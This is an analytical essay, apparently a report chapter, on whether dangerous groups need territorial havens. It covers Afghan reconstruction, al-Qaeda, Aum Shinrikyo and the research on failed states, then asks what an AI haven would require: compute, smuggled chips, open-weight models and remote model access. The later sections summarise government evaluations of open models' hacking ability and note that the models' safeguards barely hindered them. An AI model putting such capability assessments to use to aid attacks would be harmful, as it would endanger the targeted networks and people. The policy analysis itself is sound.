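The largest attempt to build up a former haven was in Afghanistan. In 2008, the US Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit the effort. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), Congress appropriated $144.7 billion for reconstruction between 2002 and mid-2021. Fighting the war cost another $763 billion. By June 2025, the reconstruction total had risen to $148.2 billion, mostly because of humanitarian aid after the Taliban took power. Of that total, $88.8 billion was for security. Adjusted for inflation, the US appropriations for reconstruction were more than 50 times what the whole world had spent on eradicating smallpox.

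The original aims in Afghanistan were to break up al-Qaeda and to keep terrorists from using the country as a haven. They soon expanded to building a democracy with a modern army, courts, schools and a growing economy. American officials reasoned that Afghans who received security and services would support their government and abandon the Taliban, which would make al-Qaeda's return less likely. This plan could solve the haven problem only if every step worked.

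The Afghan government became dependent on foreign money. In 2020, donors gave it about $8.6 billion, nearly four times its own revenue. The United States had also modelled the Afghan forces on its own, so they needed professional skills and leadership that they never developed. When the Americans decided to leave, the morale of Afghan soldiers and police collapsed. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021, reportedly without a fight, and President Ashraf Ghani fled nine days later.

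Nobody knew how large the Afghan forces were. American officials claimed more than 300,000 soldiers and police. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, later said the real number was at most 40,000 to 50,000 and the rest were "ghosts", invented so that officers could pocket their pay. His figure may be too low, but the official records weren't credible. On the day before the government fell, when the Taliban had taken most of the country, the payroll system listed 112,924 police and showed 93.5% of them present for duty.

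The money also enriched people who weakened the state. SIGAR reports that several families in the fuel business colluded in 2014 to inflate prices on American-funded contracts by more than $200 million. The country's largest private bank, which handled the salaries of soldiers and police, lost an estimated $982 million to fraud. American agencies worsened the problem by rewarding officials for spending quickly. SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse.

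The United States also relied on strongmen who created enemies. The British general Nick Carter recalled that Gul Agha Sherzai, governor of Kandahar, labeled people he wanted removed as Taliban and got foreign troops to attack them. Carter thought this drove people to join the insurgency.

SIGAR suggests that American ambitions in Afghanistan may never have been achievable, whatever the strategy or budget. Many of the former officials it interviewed agreed, though they were speaking after the collapse, when failure was easier to see as inevitable. Some blamed the exclusion of the Taliban from the 2001 peace conference, and others blamed the 2020 agreement on American withdrawal. If either group is right, better diplomacy might have saved a badly built state. SIGAR's own account is that the decision to withdraw accelerated the collapse of forces that had never been able to sustain themselves.

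### When help works

A success in nuclear security helps explain these results. In 1994, Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a poorly protected factory, enough for more than 20 bombs. The government didn't want the material and secretly asked the United States to take it. An American team of about 30 people packed it in six weeks and flew it to Tennessee. The team could weigh the uranium before leaving, and the job didn't require making Kazakhstan democratic or honest.

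The task was narrow, as it had been in Somalia, and this may matter more than the budget. Outside specialists can vaccinate people or pack uranium themselves, which makes up for much of what the local state lacks, but they can't serve as another country's judges and police forever. (The political scientist Stephen Krasner has proposed "shared sovereignty", in which foreigners hold some formal authority by agreement.) Sending more foreigners to Afghanistan may even have delayed the day when Afghan officers had to manage without them.

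People are more likely to report honestly when others can check the results. If Somali officials hid a case of smallpox, the disease spread and searchers found people with the rash. In Afghanistan, by contrast, a commander who invented 500 soldiers received their salaries, and his American advisers could report that the army was growing. Resolution 1540 has a narrower purpose than Afghan state-building, but without inspections, donors can't easily tell whether a new law has made anyone safer.

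Willingness is harder to judge. The Somali authorities concealed smallpox at first and then worked with the foreign teams, so a government can start out reluctant as long as it eventually lets outsiders in and stops obstructing them. People within a government can also want different things. Ghani certainly wanted to defeat the Taliban, but many of his officers gained more from an army that existed only on paper than from a real one.

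These few cases differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that any one condition is decisive. But they do give donors a reason to be suspicious of programmes that meet none of the conditions. Unfortunately, policing small groups is a broad task. A state has to find people who are hiding, gather evidence, protect witnesses and run prisons. When there is no attack, nobody knows whether the police prevented one or there was no plot.

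### Paying a government that helps the group

Donors give aid on the assumption that the recipient wants to stop a dangerous group but is failing to. If the recipient would rather keep the group, donors may end up paying for the haven. Aid money is easy to divert. In the model of rich and poor countries, for example, the poor country spent two thirds of its aid on other things, which for a complicit government may include the group.

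The United States gave Pakistan more than $30 billion in aid and military reimbursements between 2002 and 2017. The aid bought cooperation against al-Qaeda, and Pakistan captured many of the group's members. But it also helped fund Pakistan's army, while parts of the security services, including the army, continued to support and protect the Afghan Taliban, whom American soldiers were fighting. Washington suspended most security assistance in January 2018.

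Military aid can also give a government a reason not to defeat terrorists on its territory, because, as the political scientist Navin Bapat argued in 2011, a government that receives aid to fight them risks losing it once they are defeated. Paying for results would weaken this incentive, but donors would have to measure the results, and a government can appear to make progress by arresting a few members of a group and leaving the rest alone.

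Donors may strengthen the wrong people even when those people are genuine enemies of the terrorists. American forces trained, equipped and paid the men of Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar whom many people accused of torture and secret killings. He was effective against the Taliban until they assassinated him in 2018. Thinkers in the republican tradition would object that his foreign backers had put Kandahar's residents under a power that nobody there could check. The practical objection is that such policing drives people to join the group it is meant to suppress.

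In 2006, Patrick noted that the Pentagon was training security forces in about a dozen African countries in and around the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Officers with American training later took part in coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. The training probably wasn't the main cause of the coups, since these countries were unstable for many other reasons, but it had strengthened armies more than the institutions meant to control them. Jihadist violence in the region also got much worse.

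### What states outside the lead have for AI

Donors who want to prevent AI havens would have little to build on. In the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. They looked for rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. The 20 jurisdictions, which include the European Union, have no developer of the most advanced models but do have influence over how others use them.

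Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, and 11 had provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated. Several had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of them could act on what they found. The bans dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system is able to do, so the authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses a system before they can act.

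These figures don't directly measure whether a country could stop a small group. Four in five of the institutions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because ordinary police and customs officers would do much of the work of stopping such a group, and making a biological weapon is already a crime in many countries, whether or not a chatbot helped. Two poorer countries, Kenya and Nigeria, are also drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. But Schwab and colleagues selected jurisdictions that carry some weight in AI, so the sample leaves out many of the states that would most worry a counter-terrorism official.

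International help is mainly for testing models and using AI. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes that began work in 2024. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, though a ministry still needs engineers and computing power to use it. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance. These give poorer states information and a voice, but they don't provide inspectors. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

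Other donors have similar priorities. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and their partners announced an £80 million programme for AI development, mainly in Africa. Poorer governments have good reasons to want this help, since they expect to bear AI's disruptions and fear missing its benefits. Receiving it may also make them more willing to cooperate on safety. But computing power and technical training would also help a small group intent on harm, unless the government learns to notice misuse.

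The record suggests starting with tasks that an outsider can check. Donors could help a willing government keep a register of large chip clusters, which inspectors could check by counting the machines. Donors could also help it secure laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, then visit to test the locks. A few people using a downloaded model would be much harder to find, because they would show no visible sign like the rash that made smallpox cases easy to identify.

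## Do dangerous groups need a haven? The evidence from terrorism

Closing a haven prevents attacks only if the group can't work as well elsewhere. Many governments came to assume after 2001 that such groups couldn't, because al-Qaeda had done so much from Afghanistan. But in the early 1990s a religious sect built a nerve-gas plant near Mount Fuji, in one of the best-policed countries.

### What the Taliban gave al-Qaeda

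Al-Qaeda moved to Afghanistan after losing an earlier haven. Sudan had sheltered the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, since the early 1990s, but made him leave in May 1996 under pressure from the United States, its Arab neighbours and the UN. The American commission that investigated the 2001 attacks judged that he was much weaker when he left Sudan. The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996 and let him stay in Afghanistan.

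According to the commission's 2004 report, al-Qaeda members could enter and leave Afghanistan without visas, import weapons and drive with defence ministry number plates. They also used the state airline to bring in money. American intelligence agencies estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 men trained in camps that bin Laden supported between 1996 and 2001. Al-Qaeda could watch the trainees for months and pick a few for attacks abroad. In return for the haven, it gave the Taliban an estimated $10–20 million a year and sent fighters to help them in the civil war.

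In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at the Afghan camps, but Arsenault and Bacon think the strikes only added to bin Laden's mystique. In October 1999, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1267, demanding that the Taliban hand him over for trial. When they didn't, the Council froze their funds abroad and banned international flights by their aircraft. A second resolution in December 2000 added an arms embargo and demanded that the camps close.

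The Taliban replied that nobody had proved bin Laden's guilt and that they could not betray a guest. They also had little to lose, since only three governments recognized them, they had few assets abroad, and Pakistan, their main backer, kept supplying them. Sudan had yielded to milder sanctions because it cared more about its foreign relations. Pressure on Sudan therefore moved al-Qaeda from a host that other states could influence to one they could not.

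### Kandahar, Hamburg and Florida

The attacks of September 2001 began as a proposal by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who discussed targets with bin Laden in Afghanistan in 1999. Al-Qaeda chose the hijackers there and trained most of those who would overpower the crews. In late 1999, four students from Hamburg arrived, hoping to prepare for the war in Chechnya. They were educated and used to living in the West, so al-Qaeda recruited them for the plot instead. Three became pilots, and the fourth, Ramzi Binalshibh, couldn't get an American visa and helped coordinate the attacks from Germany.

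The September 11 pilots trained at American flight schools. The hijackers also opened bank accounts, rented flats and took test flights in the United States, and much of their money came through the United Arab Emirates. Simons and Tucker (2007), in *The Misleading Problem of Failed States*, point out that most of the operational work took place outside Afghanistan. They think al-Qaeda could have managed without the refuge, as the bombers of Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 did. Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer quoted in ASIS International's *Too Focused on Safe Havens?*, also thinks governments pay too much attention to havens.

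The comparison with Madrid and London is weaker than it looks. At least two of the four London bombers had trained in Pakistan, and the two attacks together killed fewer than 250 people, less than a tenth of the toll in 2001. In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda could choose from thousands of volunteers, and the Hamburg students could meet men who had a plan. But Afghanistan had no suitable flight schools, so the plot needed both the haven and the open societies it targeted. By July 2001 all nineteen hijackers were in the United States, so destroying every camp in Afghanistan after that would probably not have stopped them.

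### The same hosts, twenty-five years later

The UN Monitoring Team, a group of experts, still tracks al-Qaeda for the committee that the Security Council created in 1999. Radio Azadi, an Afghan broadcaster, summarized the team's *Thirty-seventh report* (2026), which covers information received up to mid-December 2025. According to the monitors, the leader of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch and his deputy live in Kabul, although the United States offers $10 million and $5 million for information about them. The monitors also report that al-Qaeda trains and advises the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacks Pakistan, and that about 250 members of a Uyghur militant group joined the Taliban's police in 2025. The Taliban deny sheltering any such groups.

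The next report, from August 2026, is more mixed. According to BolNews' *UN Report*, the Taliban moved about 2,000 Pakistani Taliban fighters and their families away from the border, and the Taliban's supreme leader warned the Pakistani group to stop its attacks or lose his support. The monitors also linked al-Qaeda's South Asian branch to an attack in Delhi in November 2025. But al-Qaeda's senior leaders remained marginalized, and it was unclear whether they could still organize attacks abroad, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

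Since 2021, al-Qaeda has had much the same hosts as it did in 2001, but it has not carried out another attack like September 11. The Taliban may be restraining it, it may have lost its best people, or airports and borders may be harder to get through. The monitors' reports don't show which of these explanations are correct, but they suggest that a friendly host is not enough for such an attack.

A government that is hostile to a terrorist group doesn't always prevent the group's attacks. The Taliban have fought the Islamic State's Afghan branch for years, yet the United States blamed that branch for the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, which killed more than 140 people. The accused gunmen were Tajiks, some of whom had been living and working in Russia.

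### A sect near Mount Fuji

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo under Shoko Asahara, who later preached that the world was about to end. Japan recognized it as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax advantages and made officials reluctant to interfere. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, including graduates of leading science departments, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought equipment and chemicals through its own companies.

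Aum's biological programme began around 1990. The sect released material in and around Tokyo several times but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. Its chemical programme was deadlier. In June 1994, members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land case against the sect, and eight people eventually died. Police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

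They had missed earlier signs. In November 1989, members of the sect had murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for families of Aum's recruits, along with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in his home but did not solve the case until 1995. Each prefecture had its own police force, and memories of religious persecution before 1945 made all these forces cautious. Japan also had no specific law against making nerve gas.

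Pressure finally came in 1995, and without it Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway would probably have been much worse. On 1 January, a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces near the sect's main compound. Aum stopped production and destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a raid, it hurriedly made a smaller, impure batch and released it on the subway, eventually killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the compound two days later.

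Aum prepared for mass killing in Japan for about five years without the government stopping it, so Japan was a haven for the group. Aum didn't need a weak or friendly government to have a haven.

Aum's case in Japan is a problem for the typology that Arsenault and Bacon propose, which sorts havens by the host's will and ability to remove a particular group. They call a haven *government-sponsored* if the host could remove the group but chooses not to, *government-enabled* if it lacks both the will and the ability, and *contested* if it wants the group gone but can't remove it. In 2014, they found all three in Pakistan: a government-sponsored haven for the Afghan Taliban, a government-enabled one for Lashkar-e-Tayyiba and a contested one for the Pakistani Taliban. By this logic, a government that is both willing and able should have no haven on its territory. Japan was able to remove Aum and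 would have been willing if it had understood what the group was doing, but the typology has no category for a government that doesn't know.

Al-Qaeda also set up a small laboratory near Kandahar airport to make biological weapons, and a Malaysian biochemist spent several months there trying to grow anthrax. The Taliban wouldn't have raided it, but the biochemist had little equipment and few qualified colleagues, and he had not produced a weapon when the American invasion ended the work. Aum had scientists, money and suppliers, and it got much further in Japan, where the police would have arrested everyone involved.

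### Collapsed states and corrupt ones

A territory with no government can be a poor haven for terrorists. In the early 1990s, al-Qaeda sent men to Somalia, which had no government. Researchers at the US Military Academy's Harmony Project, which studies captured documents, found that these men faced extortion, betrayal and a constant risk of Western military attack. Kenya, by contrast, had working infrastructure and police that al-Qaeda could usually evade, and its sovereignty kept foreign forces out.

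Patrick concludes from this in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats* that terrorists who operate across borders often do better in a corrupt but functioning state than in a collapsed one, because they need banks, telephones, airports and some personal safety. Such states also offer more protection from foreign soldiers, because other countries are more reluctant to violate the sovereignty of a working government. Patrick gives Pakistan and Kenya as examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from his book *Weak Links* (2011). For the book, he and Susan Rice ranked 141 developing countries on 20 indicators of state performance. He found that most weak states had no serious terrorist problem, and that weakness alone couldn't explain why terrorism was concentrated in the Middle East and the wider Muslim world.

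Patrick also thinks havens matter less as terrorist networks become more decentralized. His better example is the 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub, where a gunman with no known training abroad killed 49 people. His other example is the November 2015 massacre at the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, which he attributes to a cell of European citizens and residents. But all three attackers had been to Syria, and Islamic State leaders there had organized the operation.

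Simons and Tucker explain why rich countries can be good places to hide. In a Western city, a stranger can live for years without the neighbours asking who his family is. In much of the rest of the world the neighbours will ask, so a fugitive needs people to hide him. Shared belief, kinship or a code of honour secures their silence better than money, because somebody else can always pay more. Simons and Tucker compare Mauritania, whose rulers watched Islamist circles closely to ensure their own survival, with Kenya, whose government had neglected its Muslim minorities and knew little about them. On this view, a haven is often a community that the authorities don't understand, and it can exist inside an otherwise quite strong state.

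### What the statistics count

Simons and Tucker also looked at where terrorists came from. Only one of the nineteen September 11 hijackers, a Lebanese, came from a state that had ever failed. Of 312 foreign fighters captured in Iraq between April and October 2005, one was from Somalia and three were from Lebanon. About a third of the 759 prisoners held at Guantanamo Bay came from failed states, but all but ten of them were Afghans. In a 2004 count, 13% of the organizations on the US Treasury's terrorism list operated in failed states.

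All but the last of these figures are about where people came from. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudis, but their nationality is not evidence of where they trained. The Guantanamo figures could even support the opposite conclusion. Hundreds of men had left better-governed countries for Afghanistan, and American forces and their allies captured most of the foreign prisoners there or nearby.

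Oppenheim's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, *When States Fall Apart* (2014), used a larger sample of 188 countries from 1980 to 2006. He scored each state separately on authority (control of its territory), legitimacy and capacity to provide services, then tested whether more citizens of low-scoring states became international terrorists. Fragile and failed states produced no more terrorists than average states, and states with weak authority, if anything, produced fewer. The states that produced the most had strong control and little legitimacy. Oppenheim suggests that recruiters find collapsed states dangerous too, and that people without schooling are poorly suited to operations abroad.

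Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. James Piazza reported in 2008 that failing states both suffered more attacks and sent more terrorists abroad, and Brian Lai had found a similar link in 2007. Oppenheim objects to how they measured failure. Piazza counted revolutions, ethnic wars, genocides and sudden changes of regime as state failure, while Lai used civil and interstate wars. But a genocide can require a well-organized state. Piazza's measure classes Sudan as failed throughout its long civil war, although its rulers were deliberately using state power against the south.

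Bridget Coggins's *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (2015) helps explain the disagreement. Using data for 1999 to 2008, she found that most failing states were not especially prone to terrorism, but that those at war or in political collapse were. Much of this violence is part of the war. Patrick notes that of the Americans officially recorded as killed by terrorists between September 2001 and 2015, about 80% died in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

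Oppenheim's results still don't settle whether terrorists need havens, because he also counted people by country of origin. He would count a Saudi who trained near Kandahar under Saudi Arabia rather than Afghanistan. Researchers also disagree about whether Afghanistan was a failed state. Simons and Tucker accept that it could count as one because the Taliban never controlled all of it, while Oppenheim describes al-Qaeda as the welcome guest of an integrated regime.

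His dissertation has a similar gap on epidemics. He found that new viruses were less likely to emerge in fragile states than in stronger ones, and that refugees did not spread them to neighbouring countries. But a weakest-link problem also depends on whether a state can contain an outbreak once it starts. In the year he finished, Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where health services were too weak to stop it early, and it eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

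Arsenault and Bacon report that at least 39 of the 58 organizations on the American terrorist list in 2014 had a haven, and they argue that meeting in person builds trust that online contact can't. But a group's strength could also be the reason it has a haven, since strong groups are better able to take territory or bargain with a government. David Carter's *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012) found that groups whose state sponsors gave them refuge were more likely to be destroyed by the government they were fighting. A sponsor under threat can reveal where the group is. A haven may therefore make a group both more capable and easier to find.

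### From training camps to catastrophic weapons

Most of this evidence concerns guns and explosives. Very few small groups have seriously tried to use chemical or biological weapons, and the best-known cases had very different host states.

| Who | Where they worked | Host government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the guru Rajneesh, 1984 | Oregon | Capable, but did not know | 751 people ill with food poisoning, no deaths |
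| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Japan | Capable, but slow to understand | 22 deaths in two gas attacks |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | Afghanistan | Complicit | No usable biological weapon |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, 2001 | A US Army laboratory, according to the FBI | Capable, but did not know | 5 deaths |
| Islamic State, 2014–2017 | Iraq and Syria | The group itself governed | Crude chemical shells, few deaths |

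Three of the five worked in rich, well-governed states. Even if the five were a random sample of all such projects, the true share in well-governed states could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% at the usual level of statistical confidence. They aren't a random sample, because a project that fails quietly in a remote place may never become known. Controlling territory can also help with more than training. After capturing Mosul, the Islamic State used the university's laboratories for its programme.

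None of the five came close to a global catastrophe. Patrick considers the link between war-torn states and weapons of mass destruction especially weak. Pakistan and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that regularly appear on lists of weak states, and neither was at war when he wrote in 2017. That is reassuring about stolen bombs, but it is less relevant to a weapon that a group could make for itself.

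Al-Qaeda needed land because it was training thousands of men to fight. A dozen people working on a pathogen need privacy, equipment, skill and time. Of these, a haven most reliably provides time, which matters more the longer the work takes.

Suppose the police in a well-governed state have a 50% chance each year of discovering a project, while those in a haven have a 5% chance. If the work takes five years, about 3% of projects in the well-governed state escape discovery (0.5⁵), compared with 77% in the haven (0.95⁵), so a group would have a very strong reason to move. If the work takes six months, the figures are 71% and 97%. The haven's advantage falls from a factor of 25 to less than 1.4, and most groups could do the work at home without being discovered.

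Technology that speeds up the work would therefore make groups less dependent on havens and more dangerous in every country. Advanced AI might do this for some weapons, though getting materials and laboratory access could still slow a group down. The history of terrorism is a better guide to projects that take years than to ones that take weeks.

### Does closing a haven just move the group?

If closing a haven merely moves the group, the same leaders and specialists should reappear elsewhere, doing the same jobs. Attacks and serious plots should return to their earlier level, and training or fundraising should increase in the new country after the old haven closes, not before. Researchers would also need a comparison with similar groups that kept their havens, because a group can decline for other reasons. A rough estimate of *q*, the share of its chances that a group keeps after moving,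 would be:

q ≈ (group's plots after ÷ before) ÷ (similar groups' plots after ÷ before)

If the displaced group falls from 10 plots a year to 3, while the others fall from 10 to 6, then q is about 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half. A value near 1 would mean that closing the haven had almost no effect. Even a careful estimate could be misleading, because governments may find it easier to expel groups that are already in decline.

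There are too few comparable cases to estimate q well, but it seems to vary greatly. The Palestine Liberation Organization lost its bases in Jordan in 1970–71 and rebuilt them in Lebanon, where it could still attack Israel. After Israel drove it out of Beirut in 1982, its leaders settled in Tunis, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and could no longer run a border war. Al-Qaeda recovered from losing its haven in Sudan and carried out the embassy bombings two years later. After 2001, many of its leaders escaped to Pakistan, where they trained some of the London bombers, but they never again managed an attack on the scale of September 2001. Better policing, arrests and drone strikes contributed to this, as did the loss of Afghanistan.

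Recent reports also contain signs of movement between countries. One UN member state told the monitors that the Uyghur group had instructed its members in Syria and neighbouring countries to move to Afghanistan. The Islamic State's Afghan branch carried out fewer attacks in Afghanistan and more in Pakistan in the first half of 2026. Taliban pressure may have pushed it across the border, but showing this would require evidence that the same people or cells had moved.

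About two-thirds of the fighters of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are now in Africa, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), a podcast summary from a Washington think tank. Many of them joined local rebellions that later adopted the name of a global group, as Nigeria's Boko Haram did when it pledged loyalty to the Islamic State. A new war in Africa can therefore increase the continent's share even if no fighters move there from the Middle East.

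## What an AI haven would need, and whether defence can make up for it

Al-Qaeda needed land for its camps, but what a small group would need for AI depends on whether it trains a model or uses an existing one. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. Running a copy of someone else's model takes a few chips, and using a model hosted by a company takes little more than an internet connection. Only training requires a site that other states can see, so a host government's protection matters less as models the group can copy gain the dangerous abilities that only new models had before.

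### Training a leading model

The cost alone rules out nearly every small group. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost about $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the chip cluster used for it would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. Even Aum, by selling everything it owned, might have paid for the 2025 run but probably not the 2026 run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if growth continues, the leading site in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

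A developer also needs experts. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled to become a leading AI developer partly because it had too few top researchers, although it had plenty of chips and data. A country at war would find it even harder to attract such people.

The chips are in very few places. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving 18% for all other countries. It also found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Stanford University's yearly AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026), the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

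None of the states usually listed as weak could host such a project. A haven for training would have to be a rich, orderly country with plenty of electricity, perhaps like the democracy Bostrom describes that declines to monitor its residents. Other governments would see the construction long before the model existed.

This is reassuring only about the most advanced models of the day. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a $500 million run would cost about $6 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A group that wants a given dangerous ability can therefore wait until it needs less money and a smaller site.

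### Smuggled chips

American export controls have slowed China but have not kept AI chips out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

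Epoch's 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers first added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling raised this to about 530,000. For a second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, and got about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both rely partly on the same press reports. Epoch is also very unsure what share of smuggling comes to light, and assumes anything from 10% to 80%.

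Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China.

Trade records give some independent support. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low. Smugglers also supply Russia, Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

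China is itself a permissive state for chips. Reselling export-controlled chips there is legal, so the countries that make and ship them have to do all the enforcement. Under current American rules, Chinese customers can also generally rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, so users don't need to be in the same country as the chips.

Losing 3% of the world's compute may be tolerable if the aim is to keep a rival from taking the lead in training, but it's a much bigger problem if the aim is to keep chips from small groups. The alleged cases on Epoch's list range from about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro affair to six that a college student handled. If Barnett is right that a leading model needs only a few chips to run, even the smallest of these deals might have given a group enough chips to run a copy it already had.

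### Running a model that somebody else trained

How much a small group gains from open-weight models depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Capable models also need less and less equipment. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

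In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The two models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. Nobody defends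 the simulated network, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. The models' own safeguards did little to hinder them. A long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. The lag may be different for other skills, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields, which would include biology. AISI also does not predict that open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

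Still, a group that can wait half a year can obtain a strong model without a friendly government, as long as a developer somewhere publishes one. The leniency of the developer's government then matters most, and that government may be on another continent and unaware of the group. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after that, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

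Publication is therefore also a weakest-link problem, but it involves a few governments and companies rather than nearly two hundred states. That makes agreement easier, although a single lapse affects every country.

Some developers have become more careful. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The proposed ban, which China's Ministry of Commerce announced in draft in October 2026, would stop exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

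McBride and Thierer doubted that any agreement would bind illiberal governments, but China has its own reasons to restrain its developers. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. In the United States, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

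### Using a model over the internet

A group that uses a closed model through an ordinary account needs almost nothing from the territory it is in. The company that runs the model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, also require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. These controls work the same way wherever the user is.

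The host government becomes important again once somebody detects a plot. An AI company can cut off the user and alert the authorities, but it can't arrest anyone. If the police won't act, the group can switch to an open model and continue.

Hackers benefit most from this kind of protection, because they don't have to travel to their victims. In May 2021 a ransomware gang forced a shutdown of several days at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The US government believed the gang was in Russia, where the authorities have seldom prosecuted such gangs for attacking foreigners. The gang could have worked from most countries with a good internet connection, but in many of them its members would have risked prison.

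| Activity | What it needs locally | Who can stop it | What a lenient host adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | A huge data centre, a power supply to match, billions of dollars, leading researchers | Chip suppliers; the host; states that spot the site | Permission, which is useful only in a rich country |
| Running a published model | A few chips and ordinary electricity | The developer, before publication | Freedom from police raids |
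| Using a model remotely | An internet connection | The company that runs the model | Freedom from arrest if the company reports the user |

When a group moves to a poor haven, the share of its chances that it keeps, *q*, is close to zero for training and close to one for the other two activities. A group could do those two equally well at home, so the reason to move would be the physical work that AI can't do, such as growing a pathogen.

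### How much AI helps small groups now

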